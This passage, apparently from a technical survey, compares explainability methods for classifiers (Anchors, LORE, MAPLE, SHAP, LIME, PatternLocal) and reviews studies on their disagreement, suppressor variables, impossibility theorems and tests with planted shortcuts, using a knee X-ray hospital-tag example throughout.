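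They also prove that a rule can omit an important word that occurs many times. The released code independently replaces each word occurrence outside the rule with "UNK" half the time. Suppose a classifier outputs "atheism" only if a message contains both "Posting" and "Host", and a message has "Posting" once and "Host" five times. With "Posting" fixed, at least one "Host" remains in 31 of 32 altered messages on average. "Posting" alone therefore has a precision of about 97%, and the rule leaves out "Host". LIME avoids this problem because it removes every occurrence of a word together.

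Anchors also uses the predicted label and ignores changes in probability that don't change the label. If the tag raises a patient's probability of arthritis from 0.6 to 0.99, the label stays the same, so the rule can omit the tag.

The altered inputs cause other difficulties, as they do with LIME. For images, Ribeiro and colleagues cover every region outside the rule with another picture, which produces results they call "quite unrealistic". If the other picture is not an X-ray, a rule for the network that needs 40 regions to recognise a knee would have to list at least 40 regions, with the tag somewhere among them. For tables, Anchors also needs numerical features divided into bins, and the Alan Turing Institute warns that the search may find no suitable rule if the required precision is too high.

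Coverage can be measured on altered copies of one input or on a collection of real inputs, and the two results may differ a lot. In an example by Lopardo and colleagues, the rule for a restaurant review consists of the words "great", "not", "bad" and "fine", with a precision of 97% and a coverage of 12%. This coverage is the share of reviews in the collection that contain all four words, but the precision is still measured on altered copies of the one review. Similarly, a rule about the tag might be 100% precise on altered copies of one X-ray of an arthritic knee and fail on X-rays of healthy knees, so the engineer should test it on other X-rays.

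### Decision trees

Knab and colleagues list an overly simple surrogate among the causes of poor fidelity. A decision tree can represent interactions between parts. For the tag and the stamp, a tree could split first on the tag and then, if the tag is absent, on the stamp. It would match the network on all four masks, which no linear model can do.

LORE, which Guidotti and colleagues introduced in 2018 for tabular data, fits such a tree around one input. It generates the altered inputs with a genetic algorithm, a search that repeatedly changes and recombines its best candidates. The search favours inputs close to the original and looks for both those that keep its label and those that get a different one. LIME's random draws, by contrast, may include very few inputs with a different label. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) counts the need for a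 genetic algorithm as a limitation of LORE.

LORE's explanation has two parts. The first is the list of conditions the input satisfies on its path through the tree, such as "the tag is present, so arthritis". The second is a set of counterfactual rules, which describe small changes that would change the label. Here the counterfactual rule is "if both the tag and the stamp are absent, no arthritis". From it the engineer learns about the stamp, which an anchor would leave out.

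The method still requires someone to record the tag and the stamp as features, and it can still query the classifier on unrealistic inputs. Trees can also vary between runs. Because the tag and the stamp have the same effect, a small difference in the sample determines which one the tree splits on first, and the main rule may include either.

#### Softened trees

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos try to make tree surrogates smoother. They keep LIME's sampling and distance weights and fit an ordinary decision tree to the altered inputs. They then convert the tree into a small neural network, replace its sharp yes-or-no splits with gradual ones, and adjust the splits to match the classifier better. They tested the method on a neural network with four hidden layers, using eight tabular data sets. The average R² on the altered inputs for four of them was:

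| Data set | Linear surrogate | Decision tree | Softened tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 |
| Breast Cancer | 0.527 | 0.686 | 0.785 |
| Digits | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 |
| Ames Housing | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 |

The softened tree matched the network better than the linear model did on all of the eight data sets except Ames Housing. An ordinary tree did worse than the linear model on two of them, so a more flexible form doesn't always match the network better. These scores also have the same limits as any R² computed on altered inputs.

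The extra flexibility made explanations less consistent on some data sets. On Digits, the average cosine similarity between repeated explanations (1 means the same relative attributions) was 0.98 for the linear surrogate and 0.82 for the softened tree. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos suggest that more variation can increase the chance of finding the most faithful explanation. To benefit from this, an engineer would have to run the program many times and then decide which explanation to believe.

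The softened tree can give either rules or one number per feature, taken from the slope of the surrogate at the input. For an X-ray with both marks, those numbers could be small, because the output barely changes when only one mark fades. The rules would be more useful for finding the two shortcuts.

### A neighbourhood from the training data

MAPLE, which Plumb, Molitor and Talwalkar proposed in 2018, keeps a linear surrogate but learns which training examples count as neighbours. It fits a random forest to the classifier's outputs on the training data, then weights each training example by how often, across the trees, it reaches the same leaf as the input being explained. MAPLE fits the linear model to these weighted examples, so it doesn't need a kernel width or unrealistic inputs.

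MAPLE, like DLIME, fits its surrogate to real examples, so it keeps the correlations in the training data and could hide the network's reliance on the hospital tag. If the network relies on a column that records the tag, many trees in the forest will split on that column, and a tagged patient's neighbours will mostly be tagged too. The engineer might still find the shortcut by looking at the neighbours and noticing that nearly all of them have a tag.

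### Different explanations of the same prediction

People who use several of these methods often get conflicting answers. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The researchers then compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods on tables, text and images. They used enough samples that adding more barely changed the explanations, so sampling noise probably explains little of the disagreement.

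Agreement between the methods was poor on text. For a network that sorts news by topic, most pairs of methods placed fewer than 10% of their 11 highest-ranked words in the same position. The rank correlation over all the words was 0.4 to 0.6 between LIME and the other methods, and 0.2 to 0.4 between Kernel SHAP and the others.

On tabular data, the results depended on the measure of agreement. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data about defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for several defendants, meaning they tended to rank the features in opposite orders. Agreement looked better when the researchers compared each method's top five features, partly because the data had only seven features, so any two lists had to share at least three.

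Krishna and colleagues found that LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely on images, with a rank correlation of 0.90 and 95% of their top regions in common. The regions came from outlines that people had drawn around objects. There were probably few of them to rank, so the result may not carry over to an X-ray with 50 superpixels. The rank correlation between two gradient methods that scored individual pixels was only 0.001.

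Explanation methods also differ in how many features they mark as important. Pereira and colleagues compared methods on tabular data and measured how widely each explanation spread its attributions. For the best-performing models, on inputs that every model misclassified, the average entropy was 4.97 for LIME, 5.22 for Kernel SHAP and 2.57 for feature ablation, equivalent to an even spread over about 144, 185 and 13 features respectively. A shortcut would be much easier to notice in the feature ablation explanations, though concentrating on fewer features doesn't necessarily make an explanation faithful.

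These methods can disagree and all be correct because they measure different things. For the network with the tag and the stamp, for example, removing the tag alone has an effect of 0, Kernel SHAP assigns the tag 0.40, and Anchors may return a rule that doesn't include the tag. An auditor who knows what each method measures can infer from these differences that the two marks substitute for each other.

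The people Krishna and colleagues studied rarely resolved disagreements that way. In a separate study, the researchers showed 25 participants pairs of conflicting explanations for the COMPAS network and asked which they would rely on. Participants chose Kernel SHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or publication date, and another third concerned how well the explanation matched their intuition. Intuition is a poor guide for finding shortcuts. If LIME highlights the knee joint and Kernel SHAP highlights the hospital tag, someone relying on intuition would choose the joint and dismiss the evidence of a shortcut.

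*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes changing the classifier instead, by rewarding agreement between explanation methods during training. This gives developers some control over how much the methods conflict. But a network could satisfy that objective and still rely on the tag, for instance if every method highlighted the joint.

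## What a coefficient says about reliance

Running more queries reduces the noise in a coefficient, but people tend to draw conclusions that even an exact coefficient doesn't support. For example, a large coefficient on the corner of a knee X-ray doesn't by itself establish that the corner predicts arthritis in the training data, that a slight change to the corner would change the output, or that the network treats other X-rays the same way.

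### Features that matter to a model but don't predict the label

Suppose the brightness of the knee joint, *x*₁, is the sum of a disease signal *s* and the exposure *d*, which varies between X-rays for reasons unrelated to disease. An empty corner of the image shows only the exposure, so its brightness is *x*₂ = *d*. The network outputs *x*₁ − *x*₂, which equals *s*. With a joint brightness of 7 and a corner brightness of 3, the disease score is 4.

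A linear surrogate fitted to these two features has coefficients of 1 and −1. The corner's coefficient is correct, because brightening the corner by 1 lowers the score by 1. Yet the corner's brightness is unrelated to whether the patient has arthritis. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. It doesn't predict the label by itself, but it helps a model remove noise from a feature that does. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) gives the example of a model that detects epilepsy from activity in one brain region and uses a probe in an unaffected region to cancel noise. An explanation may highlight both regions.

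A highlighted background may therefore be a suppressor rather than a shortcut. If the engineer mistook the corner for a shortcut and blanked it out before retraining, she could make the network worse, because the joint's brightness alone has a correlation of only 0.71 with the disease signal when *s* and *d* vary equally. But a suppressor can still cause failures. If another clinic's software darkens the image corners, the network will subtract the wrong amount.

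*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found in tests on synthetic data that LIME, SHAP and Anchors attributed importance to suppressor variables. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) reached the same conclusion mathematically for LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations.

The credit SHAP gives a suppressor depends on the type of replacement. Suppose *s* and *d* are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and equal variance, and the X-ray has *s* = 2 and *d* = 1. With marginal replacement, the joint gets a Shapley value of 3 and the corner gets −1. With conditional replacement, they get 1.75 and 0.25, so the corner still gets credit, but it is positive instead of negative.

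*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) argues that methods which credit suppressors can't be used to answer questions about confounding, because they don't separate features that are associated with the label from features that aren't. This objection is fair if a user takes a highlighted feature to be a predictor of disease. But crediting a suppressor is not an error if the user wants to know what the network relies on, since changing the corner does change the output. The 2021 study acknowledges that it is hard to estimate how often suppressors affect explanations in practice.

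### Converting coefficients into patterns

Gjølbye and colleagues' method, PatternLocal, tries to remove suppressors from an explanation. It has three steps:

1. Fit a linear surrogate around the input, using LIME or Kernel SHAP.
2. Apply the surrogate to real training examples, giving more weight to those close to the input.
3. Score each part by how strongly it varies together with the surrogate's output across those examples.

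The score in the third step, called a pattern, is

*aᵢ* = Cov(*xᵢ*, *ŷ*) / (Var(*ŷ*) + *λ*)

where *ŷ* is the surrogate's output and *λ* is a penalty that keeps the estimate stable. The covariance and variance use the weights from the second step. Using the true labels in place of *ŷ* would explain the task and leave out what the model does.

In the knee example, *ŷ* = *x*₁ − *x*₂ = *s*. If all training examples have equal weight and *λ* is 0, the corner's pattern is Cov(*d*, *s*)/Var(*s*), which is 0 because exposure and disease are independent. The joint's pattern is Cov(*s* + *d*, *s*)/Var(*s*) = 1. PatternLocal therefore keeps the joint's coefficient at 1 and changes the corner's from −1 to 0.

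The corner's pattern is no longer zero if nearby examples count for more. For a similar problem with three features, Gjølbye and colleagues derive an exact zero for any kernel that depends only on distance, but they use the covariances of the whole data set, which weighting would change. If *s* and *d* are normal with a variance of 1, and sample weights follow LIME's formula with the ordinary distance between inputs, the patterns are:

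| Kernel width | Joint | Corner |
|---|---|---|
| Very wide | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.93 | −0.07 |
| 1 | 0.60 | −0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | −0.50 |

With a narrow kernel, the two features again look equally important. An analyst must therefore choose between a local explanation and one that fully removes the suppressor.

#### Benchmark results

Gjølbye and colleagues first tested PatternLocal on XAI-TRIS, a collection of synthetic images in which Tetris-like shapes determine the class. In some versions, neighbouring background pixels have similar noise, so a network can use the pixels around a shape to cancel the noise on it. PatternLocal marked the shapes much more accurately than the other explanation methods when the class depended on the signs of two shapes together, and when the shapes moved and rotated. But two simple edge-detection filters did about as well or better with moving shapes and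 correlated noise. Those filters never query the classifier, so a good score on this benchmark doesn't show that an explanation reflects what the classifier relies on.

The second test used brain scans that had artificial lesions and were divided into superpixels. The researchers measured the distance between the attributions and the true lesions (lower is better), first for all attributions and then only for those above 0.9, where the maximum was 1.

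| Method | All attributions | Above 0.9 only |
|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.102 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.196 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 0.166 |
| Sobel edge filter | 0.137 | 0.276 |

Gjølbye and colleagues consider the second comparison more realistic, since people often look only at the most important regions. Even in that comparison, about 83% of PatternLocal's attribution fell outside the lesions, compared with 98% for LIME, partly because superpixels don't follow the lesions' outlines. The researchers also tuned both methods' settings to match known lesions on separate scans, which an auditor looking for an unknown shortcut couldn't do.

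#### Association with the output

PatternLocal measures which features vary with the surrogate's output in real data, not which features the network relies on. In the knee example, the network relies on the corner, but the corner's pattern can be 0. A feature that the network ignores can also have a large pattern. In the earlier hospital example, the tag and the white border always occur together, and the network uses only the tag. With grey replacements, the tag gets a coefficient of 0.8 and the border gets 0, but their patterns are identical because both vary with the surrogate's output in the same way.

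An engineer could use the coefficient and the pattern value together. A corner with a large coefficient and a pattern value near 0 may be a suppressor. If both are large, the corner probably predicts the label in the training data, and she has to decide whether it will also do so at another hospital. However, PatternLocal needs representative training data and assumes that the same part of every image shows roughly the same thing, which is more plausible for X-rays than for everyday photographs.

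### The impossibility theorems

Even someone who wants to know only about reliance may learn little from an attribution. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, which the journal PNAS published in 2024, prove this for methods that meet two conditions:

- A method is complete if the attributions always add up to the model's output for the input minus its average output over a set of reference inputs.
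- A method is linear if, whenever a model simply adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution is the one it would get from its own function alone.

SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions. A model with no interactions is a sum of one function per feature, and for such a model the two conditions require a feature's attribution to equal its function's value at the input minus that function's average over the reference inputs. The attribution therefore depends on how the model behaves at the reference inputs, which may be far from the input the user cares about.

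Suppose four models each predict a disease from a single blood test. A patient has a result of 5, and the reference input has a result of 9. The doctor wants to know whether each model responds to changes in the result between 4 and 6.

| Model | Output between 4 and 6 | Output at 9 | Attribution at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 throughout | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | Rises from 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C | 0.5 throughout | 0.1 | 0.4 |
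| D | Rises from 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

All four models output 0.5 at a result of 5. An attribution of 0 or 0.4 could come from either a model that ignores small changes or one that responds strongly to them. From the attribution, the doctor learns about the output at 9 but not about the outputs between 4 and 6.

The proof generalises this construction. For any two patterns of behaviour near an input, Bilodeau and colleagues build two models that follow those patterns locally but differ further away in a way that gives both the same attribution. The proof requires that the reference inputs include some values outside the range of interest, and that the class of possible models be rich enough to contain both models, as it is for neural networks of moderate size.

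The result concerns a test that uses only the attributions to decide which of the two patterns a model fits. The test's sensitivity is the chance that it detects the second pattern, and its specificity is the chance that it correctly accepts the first, each taken for the worst-case model that fits the pattern. For any complete and linear attribution method, specificity can be at most 1 minus sensitivity, which random guessing already achieves. This limit applies to testing whether a model responds to small changes in a watermark's pixels.

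Bilodeau and colleagues prove that meeting the theorem's two conditions doesn't help an attribution method answer a question about local behaviour. Sarpong and Commey describe the theorem as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, which is wrong because SHAP satisfies both conditions.

#### Removing a part altogether

The theorem concerns changes that stay within a range around the input, for features that take many values. A surrogate on masks compares a part with its replacement, so the engineer who asks what would happen if the hospital tag disappeared is asking about a different kind of change. Completeness doesn't give her the answer either. Here are three networks that respond to a tag and a date stamp:

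| | Either mark is enough | The effects add up | Both marks are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output with both | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Output with one | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Output with neither | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Kernel SHAP coefficient of each mark | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Drop if only the tag disappears | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Kernel SHAP gives the same explanation for all three networks, although removing the tag has no effect on the first network and reverses the third network's diagnosis. The coefficient does indicate that the tag affects the output for at least one combination of parts.

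#### Whether the theorem covers LIME

Bilodeau and colleagues describe LIME as neither complete nor linear, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. This doesn't guarantee that LIME works.

They also tested the methods on networks trained on five tables and three image collections. For each data set, they trained ten networks and explained 20 test examples per network. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and checked whether the attributions identified the features the output was most sensitive to. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME sometimes did much better than guessing on tables, but no method did on images.

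The image result is little evidence of how LIME performs as people normally use it. The experiment treated every pixel as a feature and fitted LIME to 100 altered copies, far fewer than the number of pixels. A large superpixel is easier to score than one pixel, and greying it out is a much bigger change than those in the experiment.

#### Worst cases and simple models

Bilodeau and colleagues give a result about averages, which addresses the objection that their theorem concerns worst-case models that training may never produce. They take the models *axⁿ* − *x*, where *a* is drawn from a normal distribution and *n* is at least 2. At *x* = 1, under a mild condition on the reference inputs, the sign of a complete and linear attribution gives the wrong direction of the local effect for at least a quarter of these models. This result and the experiments make the theorem harder to dismiss as a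 curiosity, though neither gives an error rate for large trained networks. The researchers suggest querying the model repeatedly about the feature in question.

Later theoretical work disagrees about where the difficulty starts. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that attributions to single features fail even for very simple functions if one group of features is correlated, and proposes scoring groups of features instead. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Averaging attributions over many models restores stability but no longer fully ranks the features within a correlated group. Averaging doesn't help the engineer much, because the hospital will deploy one particular network.

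Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, argue that a model's complexity can make explanations of it uninformative. They start with all the functions that could have produced a given prediction, then keep only those that would also have produced the same explanation. An explanation is informative if the remaining functions are less complex as a group. By this standard, SHAP and anchors are uninformative if the model could be any decision tree, but become informative if the tree is known to be shallow. Gradients become informative if the model's output is known to change smoothly and slowly with the input, or if the explanation holds throughout a neighbourhood of the input. They treat LIME as an approximate gradient, which is more accurate for a narrow kernel than for LIME's default image settings.

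This standard is stricter than an audit requires. Suppose the engineer learns that painting out the tag on one X-ray lowers the output by 0.8. That answers her question about that X-ray, but by this standard it would hardly count as informative, because the set of networks that could behave this way is still enormously complex.

### Shapley values and irrelevant features

Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva have criticised Shapley values on logical grounds. They call a set of features sufficient if fixing those features guarantees the prediction, whatever values the others take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed. Otherwise it is irrelevant. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that an irrelevant feature can have a nonzero Shapley value while a relevant one has a value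 of 0. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in Boolean functions with any number of variables. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) gives a decision tree in which the feature with the largest absolute Shapley value is irrelevant.

In a small example, a network outputs 0.75 for every X-ray with a tag. Without a tag, it outputs 1 if there is a white border and 0 if there isn't. The engineer explains an X-ray with both a tag and a white border, and the program takes replacements from X-rays in which each appears half the time, independently of the other.

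| Parts kept | Average output |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.625 |
| Tag only | 0.75 |
| Border only | 0.875 |
| Both | 0.75 |

The tag adds 0.125 to the output if it comes first and subtracts 0.125 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0. The border adds 0.25 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its value is 0.125. But when the tag is present, the output is 0.75 with or without the border. Removing the border from this X-ray therefore changes nothing, while removing the tag raises the output to 1. Anyone who used these values to decide which mark affects this prediction would wrongly choose the border.

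The border does affect the classifier's output on untagged X-rays, and the Shapley value includes that effect because some of the replacement images have no tag. The dispute is therefore partly about whether an explanation should cover only the input being explained or also the inputs used for comparison. Relevance also depends on what counts as the same prediction. If only the label matters and the cut-off is 0.5, the border is relevant because it alone guarantees the label "arthritis".

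The critics who rejected Shapley values have since tried to repair them. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) added further proofs that irrelevant features can get the highest scores. According to *The Explanation Game* (2025), Letoffe and colleagues traced the problem entirely to the function that determines the worth of a set of features, which in SHAP is the average output with those features held fixed. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) sets out "corrected" scores that are 0 for irrelevant features and no others. One function that produces such scores assigns 1 to a set of features that guarantees the output and 0 to any other set. With this function, the tag in the example would get a score of 1 and the border 0.

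An auditor would struggle to use such scores on a black box. Sampling can disprove that a set of regions guarantees an output, but can't prove it. Nearly every region probably changes a large image network's score slightly, so almost all of them would count as relevant.

### From one explanation to a rule

Auditors usually explain a few predictions to learn how the network behaves in general. Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022), in *EXSUM*, measured how unreliable that generalization can be. They used SHAP to explain a language network that classifies film reviews by sentiment. In one review, "memorable" had an attribution of 0.48 and "for" had −0.02. A reader would naturally infer that strongly positive words receive high attributions and that the network ignores function words.

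Zhou and colleagues turned both inferences into rules and tested them on other reviews. The first rule predicted that any word more positive than "memorable" would have an attribution between 0.48 and 1, and was correct for 3.1% of the words it covered. The second predicted that function words would have attributions between −0.05 and 0.05, and was correct 64% of the time.

The first inference is better than the 3.1% figure suggests. The cut-off came from a word with an unusually high attribution (only 0.2% of all words score 0.48 or more), so a positive word with an attribution of 0.3 would count as a failure. When Zhou and colleagues widened the range to −0.01 to 1, the rule was correct about 90% of the time. But about 71% of randomly chosen attributions also fall in that range, so the wider rule is not very specific to positive words.

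The engineer can check her own inference the same way. Her rule might be that the tag's region has the largest coefficient in any tagged X-ray that the network labels as arthritis. If she explains 20 such X-rays, chosen at random, and the rule holds for all of them, it could still fail for up to about 14% of the rest at the 95% confidence level. Even a rule that holds for every X-ray may misdescribe what the network relies on, because it has every weakness of the coefficients it is based on.

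### Which property of the region matters

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "wolf", and the surrogate gives its largest coefficient to the region of snow behind the animal. That coefficient measures the combined effect of everything removed by greying out the region, including its brightness, its smooth texture and the outline of the animal's legs against it. The conclusion that the classifier relies on snow is therefore the reader's interpretation.

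Different interpretations of a coefficient lead to different predictions and remedies. A classifier that relies on brightness would also label a dog on white sand "wolf", and might label a wolf in snow at dusk "dog". Adding photographs of dogs in snow to the training data could teach it to use something else, but adding photographs of dogs on dark rock would not. A network that responds to a hospital tag may be using the letters, the white rectangle around them or the position of the tag, and covering the letters would solve the problem only if it is using the letters.

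More detailed attributions don't remove the ambiguity. A heat map can mark individual bright pixels without showing whether their brightness or their arrangement matters, and a positive attribution doesn't mean making a pixel brighter would raise the output. Comparing replacement values can sometimes narrow down the possibilities. If filling the snowy region with plain white leaves the output almost unchanged while grey lowers it sharply, the classifier probably responds to brightness rather than the texture of snow.

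## Tests on models with planted shortcuts

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows four explanations of one prediction by a network that judges the sentiment of film reviews. The name "eastwood" has the highest attribution in one explanation, the lowest in two (including LIME's) and a middling one in the fourth. Nobody knows what the network relies on, so a developer checking whether it relies on people's names can't tell which explanation to believe.

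A common way to test an explanation is to remove the features it ranks highest and see how far the model's output falls. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example where this test fails. A network that detects security flaws in code gave one piece of code a score of 100%. Removing the 20% of words that a gradient method ranked highest lowered the score to about 28%, and a second gradient method did the same with quite different words. A random selection of words explains nothing, yet removing 20% of the words at random lowered the score to about 12%.

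Experimenters plant a shortcut by adding to the training data a feature that predicts the label, so they know in advance which feature the explanation should identify. They then train a model and check whether the explanation identifies it.

### Making sure the model uses the shortcut

Planting a feature doesn't force a network to use it. If every arthritic knee in the training set has a hospital tag and no healthy knee does, a network can reach 100% accuracy by using the tag, the joint or both. An explanation that highlights the joint might then be correct.

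*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) solves this by making all the other features useless for predicting the label. Applied to the X-rays, its method would label each image "arthritis" or "no arthritis" by coin toss, then add a tag to the images labelled "arthritis". The joint no longer predicts the label, so a network that ignores the tag should be right half the time. Such a network has less than a 1 in 10⁴³ chance of getting at least 190 of 200 test images right, so a network with 95% accuracy on those images must be using the tag.

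Bastings and colleagues keep the original labels and check after training whether the network uses the planted words. They test it on texts in which only those words predict the label, and compare it with a network of the same type trained without those words. If the first network is almost always right and the second is right half the time, the first must be using the planted words.

Neither method shows that a network uses every part of what the experimenters planted. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images where objects in the centre and at the edge both mattered for the label. It reached 100% accuracy using only the objects at the edge. They therefore set a network's weights by hand to count the pixels of each colour, so they know exactly which pixels affect the output. However, an explanation method could do well on a hand-built network and badly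 on a trained one.

A network can also use the absence of a shortcut. If only images of arthritic knees have a tag, a correct explanation of a "no arthritis" prediction might highlight the empty corner where the tag would have been. Zhou and colleagues allow for this by counting attributions anywhere the planted feature could appear, whether or not the image has it.

### LIME's own simulations

The oldest of these tests come from the 2016 LIME paper. Ribeiro and colleagues began with models simple enough to read, so they didn't need to plant anything. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees to classify reviews of books and DVDs, and limited each model to at most ten words per review. LIME's explanations, also limited to ten words, included over 90% of the words the models used.

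Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin compared LIME with a greedy method that removes the most influential word, then the next, until the prediction changes. The greedy method did much worse on decision trees, where removing one word often has no effect. LIME has an advantage there because it removes many words at once. But the test measured only recall, the share of the right words that LIME listed, so it doesn't show how many wrong words LIME also listed. The logistic regressions were also an easy case, because LIME explains linear text models well, as Mardaoui and Garreau later proved.

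Another simulation tested whether explanations help a user decide which predictions to trust. Ribeiro and colleagues labeled a random 25% of the words untrustworthy, and counted a prediction as untrustworthy if removing those words from the review changed it. A simulated user instead removed the words from the surrogate, and distrusted the prediction if the surrogate's output changed. For every classifier they tried, this user made better decisions with LIME than with the greedy method, a gradient method or random words.

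The simulation closest to an audit added ten artificial features to the reviews. In the training and validation data, each feature appeared in 20% of the reviews in one class and 10% in the other. In the test data, it appeared in 10% of the reviews in each class. Each feature was therefore a weak shortcut. If the classes are equally common, two-thirds of the training reviews that contain the feature belong to the class where it appears more often. Ribeiro and colleagues then trained random forests until they had pairs whose validation accuracy differed by no more than 0.1 percentage points but whose test accuracy differed by at least 5 points.

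The simulated user saw explanations of a few predictions by each forest, marked any artificial features in them as untrustworthy, and chose the forest with fewer predictions that depended on the marked features. Over 800 runs, the user picked the better forest more often with LIME than with the greedy method. With the gradient method, the user did only slightly better than guessing.

The choice of predictions shown to the user also mattered. Ribeiro and colleagues' submodular pick method explains every input, then selects a few explanations that together cover as many important features as possible. It worked better than choosing inputs at random, especially when the user saw only a few. If 10% of a hospital's X-rays have a tag and the engineer picks five at random, there is a 59% chance that none of the five has a tag. But the method depends on matching the same feature across inputs, which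 is simple for words. Ribeiro and colleagues left matching image regions to future work.

The simulated user recognised every artificial feature. The results therefore show that LIME lists these features often enough for a reader who knows which features are suspect to tell two random forests apart.

### Birds on sky, dogs on bamboo

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted a shortcut in photographs. They cut out birds and dogs, pasted all the birds onto pictures of sky and all the dogs onto pictures of a bamboo forest, and trained a small network to tell the animals apart. When they showed it the backgrounds with no animals, it still predicted the animal paired with each background 97% of the time.

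They then explained 190 images with 15 methods. LIME and Kernel SHAP each used 1,000 altered copies, and LIME divided each image into 50 regions. Adebayo and colleagues compared every explanation with two expected maps. One gives full attribution to the whole background and none to the animal. The other takes the method's own explanation of the background without the animal, and blanks out the place where the animal would stand. They measured similarity with an index on which identical images score 1:

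| Method | Similarity to a map of the whole background | Similarity to the method's own background map |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Gradient | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| VarGrad | 0.08 | 0.98 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the scores that the methods can identify the background shortcut. But the scores are hard to interpret. For example, VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies when noise is added to the image, has the highest score in one column and nearly the lowest of the 15 methods in the other.

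The map of the whole background is probably too strict. A network might recognise bamboo from a few stalks, and a faithful explanation would highlight only those stalks. The other map is too lenient, because it tests only whether a method treats the background the same way with and without an animal. A filter that traces edges and never queries the network would probably pass, since the bamboo's edges are in the same place in both images. Adebayo and colleagues' random-noise baseline scored almost 0, but assigning random attributions to LIME's 50 regions would have given a fairer baseline for LIME.

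Zhou and colleagues object to the expected maps. They found that a network trained on these images can reach high accuracy from either the backgrounds or the animals alone, so a correct explanation might give some attribution to the animal. They add that a background with a dog-shaped hole still shows that the missing animal is a dog, so an explanation that highlights only the background could describe a network that uses the dog's outline.

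The objection is sound, but the test is still of some use. The result on empty backgrounds shows that the background is enough to determine the label, so an explanation that ignored it completely would be misleading. The test can't establish how much attribution the animal should get, so a LIME score of 0.59 doesn't measure how wrong LIME was.

#### The 54-person study

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people, recruited through a university mailing list, to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. More than 80% reported some experience with machine learning. The participants saw photographs of dogs, each with the predicted breed and an explanation of the prediction. They then answered, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), whether they would recommend the model for sale. One network had learned to associate each of ten breeds with a background,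 such as beagles with a canyon.

The study did not show anyone LIME or Kernel SHAP. It used the gradient, SmoothGrad (an average of gradients over noisy copies of the image) and integrated gradients. The average ratings were:

| Explanation shown | Normal network | Network with the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

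With the gradient and SmoothGrad, participants clearly preferred the normal network. With integrated gradients, they rated the network with the shortcut slightly higher, even though that method had the best score of the three for similarity to the whole background. Most participants noticed that the explanations of the network with the shortcut did not highlight what they expected, but some still recommended that network.

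They rejected other faulty networks, such as one trained on random labels, more firmly, but mainly because those networks predicted the wrong breeds. The network with the shortcut was tested on dogs in front of their usual backgrounds, where its predictions would mostly have been right.

Adebayo and colleagues chose the gradient partly because they regard LIME and SHAP as approximations to it. That is a weak reason to apply the results to LIME, which by default measures how a network responds to an image when half of it is missing. LIME's patches also look different from a map of individual pixels, and people may read them differently.

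### Blur, dimming, hue, noise and watermarks

Zhou and colleagues used pairs of bird species that are hard to tell apart, such as the common tern and Forster's tern, and assigned the labels at random. They then altered every image in one of the two classes in one of five ways:

- blurring the outer part of the picture
- dimming the centre
- shifting the hue in a stripe
- replacing random pixels in a stripe
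- printing "IMG" and four digits somewhere inside a rectangle

Of the 100 networks trained, 70 exceeded 95% accuracy. For those 70, the score was the share of total attribution, ignoring signs, that fell in the area the alteration could affect. A perfect explanation would score close to 100%, and a random one would match the area's share of the image.

No method came close to 100% consistently. GradientSHAP did best, with 69% of the attribution in areas that covered 40% of the image on average. It uses the network's gradients, so this result is weak evidence of how well Kernel SHAP would do. Zhou and colleagues plot LIME's results for each alteration but give no average to compare with the 69%. They used LIME's default image settings, with Quickshift to segment the image.

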